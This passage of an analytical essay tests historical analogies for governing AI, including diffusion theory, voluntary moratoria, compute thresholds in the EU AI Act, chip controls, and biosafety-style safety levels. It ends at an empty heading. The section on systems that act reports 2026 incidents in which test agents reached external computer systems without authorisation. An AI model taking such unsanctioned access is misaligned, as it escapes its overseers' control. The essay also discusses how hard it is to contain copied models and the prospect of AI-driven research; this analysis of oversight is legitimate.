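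Jeffrey Ding's theory is that countries gain power by spreading new technologies widely through their economies. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated it with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries. Japan is the most useful case because the older theory, that power goes to whoever leads the newest industries, predicted the wrong outcome there. Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading industries in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States. Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

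David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had only about half as many people as the United States. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its income per head reached about 85 percent of the American figure and its total output 71 percent. That answers the claim that Japan was never a contender, but its smaller population could still have held it back.

If Ding is right, a six-week delay in training one model makes almost no difference to the economic balance between the United States and China, and governments have less reason to fear a pause than they may think. But his theory is about productivity, so it doesn't address the worry that the first superintelligence will bring military dominance. Daniel Drezner also complains that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has already transformed the economy. Ding answers that researchers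 can get some idea earlier, for instance by counting how many fields of technology have patents that mention it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same history to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to adopt them, and spreading them through society, and they argue that each step has its own speed limit. Electricity, for example, brought its gains to factories only after they were redesigned, which took nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station.

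Adoption is slower still where errors have serious consequences. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI system can't simply read it.

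Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and limit harm, over nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI. Early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be. Releasing open models, which anyone can download, would help if AI is a normal technology, but they admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it because they think concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure.

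Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), limits the conclusions that the historical pattern can support. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified exceptional measures. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. For misuse, they rely on a different precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders eventually used these tools more effectively than attackers did, but in the meantime 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

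Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the nuclear comparison because they think AI has nothing like enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Supporters of chip controls think it does. But both sides expect such controls to weaken, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months' head start could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides mainly disagree about whether those months justify the controls.

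### Use, depth of use and economic effect

How well AI fits the old pattern depends on what one measures. Measured by simple use, AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households, and the telephone about six. Generative AI had reached 62 percent of individuals in the United States by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* The comparison favors AI, because trying a free chatbot is much quicker than wiring a house.

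Nearly 90 percent of users use the tools every week, but only a quarter, or about 15 percent of the population, use them every day. Two surveys show the share of workers who use the tools at work still growing towards half, but a third shows a decline.

Adoption figures make organisations look further along with AI than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88 percent of organisations surveyed used AI and that 70 percent used generative AI in at least one business function, but a firm counts towards the second figure even if only its marketing department uses generative AI. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, only a net 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI in the next three years, so most of the remaining growth will have to come from firms using it more.

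Working hours are probably the best measure of depth. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours in August 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis put the share at 5.7 percent in August 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the share grew by at least 60 percent in a year, and at that rate it would pass half of all working hours around the beginning of 2030. Adoption usually slows long before that point, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that a small share is weak evidence of slow diffusion when the share is growing quickly.

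The measured economic effect is smaller still. The 2024 finding included an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. The same ratio would give about 1.4 points for 2025. Yet in the spring of 2026, Thompson found that the American economy had ordinary growth and unemployment below 5 percent. Some of the benefit doesn't appear in those statistics because most of the tools are free or nearly free. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion the year before.

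*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that these figures fit two explanations. Firms may be slow to absorb AI, or they may be at the bottom of a "productivity J-curve", in which they spend heavily on reorganising before output rises. Electricity followed something like the second path, so the lack of productivity gains doesn't show whether AI will take as long. Some people also expect more advanced systems to remove the obstacles by learning on the job and working out how to fit into a company. No past technology could do that, and slow uptake of today's tools is weak evidence about whether future ones will.

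Sectors also differ widely from the average. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach wide use. The slow-diffusion pattern may therefore be a good guide to hospitals but a poor one to frontier AI labs, which are software companies.

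### Technologies that people held back

Some researchers look for technologies that did not spread. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. A longer version, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, mentions radiological weapons, weather weapons, atomic-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled voluntarily. Many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, delay and abandonment, but he says many still need much more analysis.

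The research group AI Impacts looks for a broader set of cases, in which someone had a strong incentive to develop or deploy a technology but refused, hesitated or showed caution (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Its studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Anthropic's six-week postponement would probably count as a resisted temptation under this definition, whereas Maas would class it only as a delay.

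The definition affects what the evidence seems to show. AI Impacts treats nuclear power as a technology that societies held back, whereas *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* partly credits the nuclear regime for the fairly large amount of nuclear power the world has safely produced. Both descriptions are accurate, so nuclear power can be evidence for both restraint and supervised expansion.

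Motives are harder to establish. To count an abandoned weather weapon as a case of restraint, a historian needs evidence that the people in charge expected it to work, since giving up a weapon because it doesn't work isn't restraint.

In one of the AI Impacts cases, rivals didn't follow Western restrictions but gained less from this than one might expect. Western countries kept strict rules on vaccine trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Russia and China relaxed some of theirs and approved vaccines first. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Chinese AI labs could also gain less from looser rules if they depend on American models as much as ChinaTalk estimates, but only until they caught up.

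### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Suppose an adviser wants to know whether a voluntary moratorium on frontier AI would hold. The histories by Vermeer and by Aidinoff and Kaiser include four attempts to get scientists or developers to show restraint.

| Voluntary moratorium | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing on nuclear fission, 1939 | Some physicists refused | No |
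| Certain genetic experiments, 1974 | Laboratories observed it | Yes |
| Editing human embryos, from 2015 | One researcher broke it in 2018 | No |
| Training the most powerful AI, 2023 | Even many signatories ignored it | No |

An adviser who has heard only of Asilomar sees a success rate of 100 percent. This is selection bias, which comes from choosing cases by their outcome, and it distorts explanations as well as rates. The National Academy of Sciences backed the 1974 moratorium, so the adviser might conclude that a moratorium succeeds when a trusted body coordinates it. But national academies and the World Health Organization were also involved in the debate over embryo editing, and agreement still broke down, so a trusted body may be necessary but clearly isn't enough.

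The remedy is to choose cases by their features before looking at how they ended, and to search for failures as hard as for successes. Ding did this with Japan, and Vermeer partly did it by including encryption. Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. People who think only of famous inventions will conclude that restraint never works. Maas's list corrects for that, but it contains only technologies that people delayed or gave up. Showing how often restraint succeeds would also require a list of comparable technologies that went ahead.

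The success rate across all four moratoria is 25 percent, but the rate depends on which cases the adviser counts as relevant, which is the reference class problem. If the adviser thinks AI research most resembles biology, where scientists themselves raised the alarm, the rate is 50 percent. If rivalry between states or companies seems more important, the relevant cases are fission and AI, and the rate is zero. One doubtful judgement can change the rate just as much. The researcher who edited the embryos went to prison, and if the adviser counts that moratorium as having held with one violation, the rate for biology rises to 100 percent.

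These groups are too small for the adviser to take the percentages literally. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. In the original count, it changes 100, 50, 25 and 0 percent to 67, 50, 33 and 25. The estimates still differ, but one or two cases no longer produce an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

A better remedy is to say in advance why a moratorium would hold and then group the cases by that reason. The 1974 pause was temporary, concerned a narrow technical danger and involved a fairly small community of researchers. A short pause on one kind of training run, agreed among a few labs, would resemble it more closely than an open-ended halt to AI would, although the labs would give up far more money than those researchers did. If no single grouping is clearly right, the adviser can report the answer for each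 and see whether the decision changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI risk has any useful reference class, so they reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They still group AI with electricity and computers when they predict how fast it will spread. These positions can be consistent, since economists have observed several general-purpose technologies spread and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But the prediction still depends on which technologies they group with AI. AI coding assistants, which are much more similar to frontier AI, spread in years, while electricity took decades.

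## Where patterns from past technologies fail to carry over to AI

Electricity is a poor guide to the spread of coding assistants, because installing one doesn't require rebuilding a factory. Sceptics make a similar argument about control. They say governments managed earlier dangerous technologies because those technologies changed slowly, needed materials that inspectors could weigh, belonged to states, frightened everyone at once, and did nothing until a person used them, and that AI has none of these properties. Hatz is right that even a loose comparison can provide a useful warning, but anyone who predicts that an old method of control will work again has to show that the conditions that made it work still hold.

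The objections differ a good deal in strength, and the most common one, about speed, gets the history partly wrong.

### Rules that arrive late

Measured in years, law has responded to AI fairly quickly, although people often complain that it is too slow. The table counts from the bombing of Hiroshima, the Wright brothers' first flight and the release of ChatGPT.

| Rules | First use | Binding from | Delay in years |
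|---|---|---|---|
| American control of atomic energy (Atomic Energy Act) | 1945 | 1946 | 1 |
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970 | 25 |
| International air navigation (Paris Convention) | 1903 | 1922 | 19 |
| American federal rules for civil aviation (Air Commerce Act) | 1903 | 1926 | 23 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | 2022 | 2025 | 3 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | 2022 | 2027 and 2028 | 5 to 6 |

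The last row makes Europe look quicker to regulate than it was, since employers and banks were using AI to assess people well before 2022. Nuclear law came quickly only where one government could act alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that even domestic rules for nuclear power grew piece by piece over seventy years.

Late rules for past technologies could still work because the technologies had changed little. A nuclear bomb in 1970 needed enriched uranium or plutonium, as it had in 1945, and an aeroplane in 1922 still had to land somewhere an official could inspect it. AI models change far more while lawmakers deliberate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to *Efficiency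 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023.

These figures give some idea of how far AI capabilities could advance during a regulatory delay. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In those 487 days, the time horizon would grow about thirteenfold at the faster rate and five- to sixfold at the slower one. This estimate extrapolates from mostly software tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

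The pace of AI progress may also change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of AI models into a single scale and found that the leading models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Their method isn't accurate enough to confirm this acceleration, because it also detected one in 38 percent of simulations that contained none.

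How much a delay matters depends on the rule. A hiring tool that discriminates against women does the same harm whether the newest models can work alone for an hour or a week, so a rule against it will still be useful in 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave Brussels more time and left the faults in place. The delay did not change the dates for rules on the largest general-purpose models, where the pace of AI progress matters most. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, block them from the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

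A better reply to the sceptics is that a rule doesn't have to depend on a date. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, however fast that happens. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a similar rule for AI labs. Each lab would publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and would state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. Such a rule would keep pace with development only if the checkers could. FAI's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025) offers some hope that they can, arguing that governing is mental work, so the people who govern AI will have AI to help them.

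### Inputs that inspectors can count

Nuclear inspection depends on accounting for material. A bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no design has reduced that to a few grams. The material is hard to make, gives off radiation, and can't be in two places at once.

Specialised chips are AI's closest equivalent to a scarce material. Supporters of chip controls concede that the comparison with uranium is imperfect, since chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect. Finished models are a much bigger problem because they are easy to move and copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the original in place. An inspector can weigh the uranium from a dismantled bomb, but a lab that deleted a dangerous model on its government's orders would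 have no comparable way to convince other governments that every copy was gone.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An agency that watches large data centres could therefore catch someone training a leading model but miss someone running a stolen one. He concludes that a government that fears a certain kind of model has to prevent anyone from training it, because containing it afterwards may be too hard.

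The best reply is that inspectors can count chips at the factory. A small number of plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold, some of which smugglers have hidden. Hatz's review includes a 2023 study of nuclear verification by Baker, who thinks the problems of verifying AI could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. But this would require governments to focus on hardware and develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

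### What cheaper training does to legal thresholds

Even with a perfect count of chips, a government learns less each year about what AI developers can build, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of threefold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold. They used models that Meta had built by the same recipe in several sizes to see how much ability extra computation adds, then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. They had only three such families of models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

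This matters for the EU AI Act because Article 51 classifies some general-purpose models as posing a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

Suppose that some level of ability takes exactly 10^25 operations today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years the same ability takes

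10^25 / 3^3 = 10^25 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

operations. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last column shows how many chips would do the work of 10,000, given the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed instead of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 |
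| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10^19 | Fewer than one |

The table's bottom row is hard to believe, and the others may not hold for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most valuable improvements help mainly in large training runs. An often-cited estimate is that the total gain over ten years was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the paper suggests the gain could be only twentyfold, or about 1.35-fold a year. A run of 10^23 operations is much larger, but extending the table until a dangerous model fits on a home computer, a possibility Barnett raises, probably assumes too much.

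A fixed threshold goes wrong in two ways. A model as capable as those that worried European lawmakers in 2023 may need far less than 10^25 operations by 2026 and so escape the presumption. The computation that goes into the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models now covers many ordinary ones. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

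*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act permits such changes but contains no formula for them. A higher threshold would exclude the ordinary models but also miss more of the capable, efficient ones. Starting from 10^25, the EU would have to multiply the threshold by five every year to follow the largest models, but divide it by three every year to follow a fixed level of ability. After three years, the thresholds would be 1.25 × 10^27 and 3.7 × 10^23, which differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

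Lawmakers therefore have to decide which risk a training-compute threshold should address. The threshold should rise if they are worried about the newest models because nobody yet knows what those models can do, and fall if they are worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Drafters of international agreements haven't settled this either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to prohibit training above a certain limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

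Developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold without making their models much less capable. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, or let a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing legal regime attaches any duty to the computation a model does during use. The regimes also have no independent technical way to check the training figures that developers report.

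Controls on chips hold up better than thresholds do, but mostly as a means of delay. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a country that could get only a tenth of the leader's chips but learned of every new training method immediately would reach the leader's present level in about two years and one month. At sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. The leader would have advanced by then, so the controls preserve a gap but don't stop any particular ability from spreading. They also limit how many copies of a model the country can run at the same time, which would matter a great deal if models did most of the research.

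Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research on better training methods, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a discovery.

### Private owners

The United States could bring atomic energy under control within a year because the government already had nearly all of it. It had paid for the bomb and the plants during a war, and there were no commercial customers or investors who might object.

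Frontier AI belongs to private companies. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) sees this as the main obstacle that Maas neglects. He points to the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024. The states committed to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. The companies' spending commitments also make them harder to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, so a long pause would leave the company paying for computers it had less use for.

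States still have power over AI companies. American export controls have restricted access to advanced chips, and the EU can now fine developers and bar them from its market. But governments change their policies. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping the controls on chips.

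The sceptics are right that AI is not owned by governments as the bomb was, but the bomb is an unusual case. Private companies have always built aeroplanes and run banks, and outsiders inspect them. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. This supervision later became a matter of law. Aviation also shows the danger of letting inspection become a formality. The American regulator let Boeing check parts of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

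Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty such mechanisms, from referees to auditors, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They infer that a single lab could start by publishing who inside it has the power to stop a training run. The advice is easy to follow, but a lab that goes first would want to know how many single rules failed to develop into lasting mechanisms. The collection can't show this because it contains only mechanisms that lasted.

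### A disaster that everyone can see

Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the trenches of the First World War. These disasters had obvious causes. AI hasn't produced a disaster like these, and experts disagree about whether it will.

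Concern about AI has so far come and gone with politics. Two years after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and that year's summit was about "AI Action". Many attendees described it as a trade show. By mid-2026, fears about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to arrange government tests of new models before release, but taking part was voluntary and the tests were secret.

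Röhrlich's account of the early nuclear order shows that the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce international agreement by itself. A catastrophe isn't always necessary, either. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the gases that were damaging the ozone layer, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Governments still struggle to act on climate change, even though scientists agree about the problem.

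The difference between the ozone and climate cases probably has less to do with alarm than with the cost of acting. A fairly small number of companies made the ozone-depleting gases, and they could develop substitutes, whereas whole economies run on fossil fuels. Frontier AI has few producers, like the ozone case, but no substitute, like the climate case. Even without a disaster, the producers might reach a narrow agreement, for example on who inspects their models, but they are unlikely to agree to stop making them.

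A disaster involving AI might also fail to have the effect people expect, because its cause could be unclear. People knew an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, but if a cyberattack shut down a power grid, investigators might need months to establish whether an AI model had made it possible, and the company that built the model would have a strong incentive to dispute their findings.

### Systems that act and help to build their successors

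A warhead stays in its bunker until someone moves it, so earlier rules could focus on the people in charge and assume the technology would do nothing by itself. That assumption no longer holds for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In several incidents in 2026, agents that labs were testing reached external computer systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

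Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, conclude that the law should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They are describing the role these systems play and do not claim that the systems are conscious. Rosenbacke and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it. Because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who wrote it has left, they would give every agent a named owner and an expiry date.

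The older approach seems sounder here because a court can fine a company or order its managers to change what they do, while it's unclear what a court could do to a model. But holding the owner responsible controls an agent only if the owner notices the problem in time, and software can do a lot in two months.

AI also differs from earlier technologies because it does some of the work of improving itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims measure different things, and both come from companies that sell AI. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic's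 researchers sorted its development work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, asks whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computers or human researchers. In his model, an explosion requires two things to grow quickly enough. One is capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the tasks only humans can do slow down the rest of the research. The other is efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power. If that grows too slowly, the same computers are spread over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

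His central estimates satisfy both conditions, but they only narrowly meet the one on efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires a factor of at least 2. When he varied the numbers across the published estimates, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that labs need for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage for either purpose could prevent an explosion.

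Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his result. Efficiency gains also determine how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. Nobody outside the labs can measure these gains well at the frontier, so requiring labs to report them would help governments with both problems.

If AI came to do most of the research, this would be the sceptics' strongest point, because aeroplanes never designed their successors. The slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy would offer little protection, because the labs use their own systems first. For now, people still choose the research goals at both companies, so the historical comparisons haven't yet failed in this respect. They could fail quickly, though, and a regulator who waited for clear evidence might get it too late to act on it.

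### Safety levels and other borrowed designs

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. At level 1, laboratory staff handle harmless microbes on an open bench, while at level 4 they work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or pressurised suits. Anthropic's levels likewise required stricter protection for more dangerous models.

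The biosafety system works well because a laboratory usually knows what it is handling. Other scientists have studied how the organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, so staff can choose precautions before they open the tube. But each new AI model differs from the last, and a lab finds out what it can do by testing it after training, which can miss some of its capabilities.

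Anthropic has changed its policy several times. In October 2024 it distinguished more clearly between the abilities that call for more protection and the protections themselves. In May 2025 it applied level 3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4, not because it had established that the model needed them, but because it could no longer rule that out. Biologists are similarly careful with a sample they can't identify, so the comparison with biology still worked reasonably well. The February 2026 rewrite moved the policy further from that comparison by building it around published safety plans and risk reports and dropping the company's earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

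Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels from biosafety, but not the independence of the people who write the rules. A laboratory that studies Ebola can't redefine level 4 when protective suits become too expensive, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels, decided which applied to its models, and amended them while competing with other labs. The amendments alone don't show that the borrowing failed, since American health agencies have also revised their biosafety manual several times since 1984. A public body could write and amend the levels even if only the lab had the expertise to test its models.

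The EU's AI Act borrows mainly from product safety law, which checks a product with a known purpose before it goes on sale, so the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. This suits a tool for screening job applicants but not a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose, and lawmakers had to add rules for such models in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call fitting AI into existing legal categories the "analogy trap", though they admit that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully. The EU partly escaped this trap by writing separate rules for general-purpose models, but it then tied them to a fixed number of operations.

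### Which patterns survive

Some methods for governing past technologies don't work at all for AI. A government can't recover a copied model the way it might recover stolen uranium, and it can't assume that a dangerous system will stay where its owner put it. A fixed limit on computation also fails, because the same number of operations produces more capable systems every year.

Chip inspections and treaty negotiations fail to carry over to AI only because of their timing. Both depend on a bottleneck that exists today, and based on the figures above, chip controls might delay a determined rival by one to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency took 12 years to open. An AI agency could still copy some of its methods, but governments would have to agree on and test those methods before knowing whether they were needed. Alarm may well come late too, if people agree about a danger only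 after the model that causes it has spread.

Outsiders' power over private companies has changed least. Regulators can still inspect a lab, fine it or shut it out of a market, much as they can with a bank or an aircraft maker, and managers are still accountable for what their systems do. These comparisons hold only while a few identifiable companies build the most capable models.

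## Whether the models' assumptions and numbers can be justified

Formal models don't depend on precedents, but they still need assumptions and numbers, and some critics doubt that politics is regular enough to supply them.

People in AI safety run into this doubt when they ask whether their own past work did good or harm. Their warnings about powerful AI, for example, may have encouraged some people to build it. One explanation is that social and political processes are inherently chaotic. In that case, more research on strategy wouldn't help much, though running many simulations of societies like ours might. The opposing explanation is that researchers still lack good concepts. On this view, politics looks arbitrary for the same reason planetary motion did before Kepler, and simulating a society requires a theory of it first. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Ngo is similarly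 hopeful about minds, and takes seriously the idea that there are deep, principled theories of intelligence still to be discovered.

Kepler's example proves less than it seems to, because a system can follow known laws and still be chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin the forecast. Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be in a thousand years but not in a few hundred million. Weather forecasters can't predict a storm two months ahead, but they know summer will be warmer than winter. Politics may also be chaotic in some respects and not in others. The date on which a lab postpones a training run could depend on which director missed a meeting, while the effect of a larger prize on how hard labs compete could be fairly predictable.

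Unlike a theory of planetary motion, a theory of an AI race can change the behavior it describes. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, suggest that talk of an AI race with China may bring one about, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and provokes more. Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, a model could also start a race by convincing each firm that its rival would race.

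The sceptical essay *Playing in the dark* draws a warning from the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara's young quantitative analysts were among the most talented people of their generation, and the record shows that they reasoned carefully at every step, yet the outcome was a catastrophe. The warning about confidence in numbers is fair, but it doesn't favour historical reasoning, because the officials Khong studied relied on historical analogies in the same war.

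### An older quarrel in political science

Political scientists had a version of this argument in the 1990s. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro reviewed formal theories that assume people choose whatever best serves their goals. They concluded that these theories had explained surprisingly little about actual politics, partly because theorists adjusted them afterward to fit what had happened. Voting is the standard example. If one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the right result is worth $10,000 to a voter, then voting is worth a tenth of a cent, too little to justify the trip to the polling station. Millions of people vote anyway. Some theorists responded by adding a sense of civic duty to the voter's payoff, but that change lets the theory fit any level of turnout, because theorists can assume the sense of duty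 is as large as they need.

Stephen Walt made a related complaint about research on war and deterrence in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999). He thought that formal work in the field was precise but seldom original, and that its authors rarely tested it against evidence. Among the replies, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow put logical consistency first, because no amount of evidence can rescue an argument that contradicts itself. (The co-author of the model of the AGI race is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita.)

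Clarke and Primo's *Modernizing Political Science* (2007) offers a different defence, which doesn't treat models as true or false. It compares them to maps. A subway map distorts a city's geography but gets passengers to the right station, and a model should likewise be judged by whether it resembles the world closely enough for a given purpose. The paper lists five purposes: giving insight into a general class of problems, organising known facts, producing unexpected results, exploring causes through "what if" questions, and forecasting. A model can fail at forecasting and still be valuable. For example, Anthony Downs's model of elections implies that two parties will both adopt the median voter's policies. They don't, but the model taught political scientists a great deal about how candidates compete.

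Clarke and Primo also argue that testing a model's predictions reveals nothing about the model. If its assumptions are true, its predictions must be true, so they need no testing. If the assumptions are false, the predictions may still be right by luck. Modellers nearly always know that their assumptions are false. In *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*, Clarke and Primo give the example of treating a state as a single actor, as the models of rival states do. According to Inside Higher Ed, they blame the fashion for testing on "physics envy", social scientists' wish for their work to resemble the hard sciences.

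This goes too far. An assumption can be false by a little or by a lot, and repeated failed predictions are one way to tell which. Readers who liked Clarke and Primo's book based on these ideas also disagree about what follows from it. Pepinsky (2012), in *Models Apply Here*, agrees that models are objects without truth values and doesn't think this makes them useless, while Lauderdale (2012), in *A Model Discipline*, accepts their larger points but disagrees about what to demand of a theoretical model. Judging a map by its use is still a demanding standard. A passenger who used a subway map to estimate a walking distance could be badly wrong, and readers of a model of AI labs can make the same mistake if they use its percentages when only the directions of its effects are reliable.

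### What makes labs race in Gan's model

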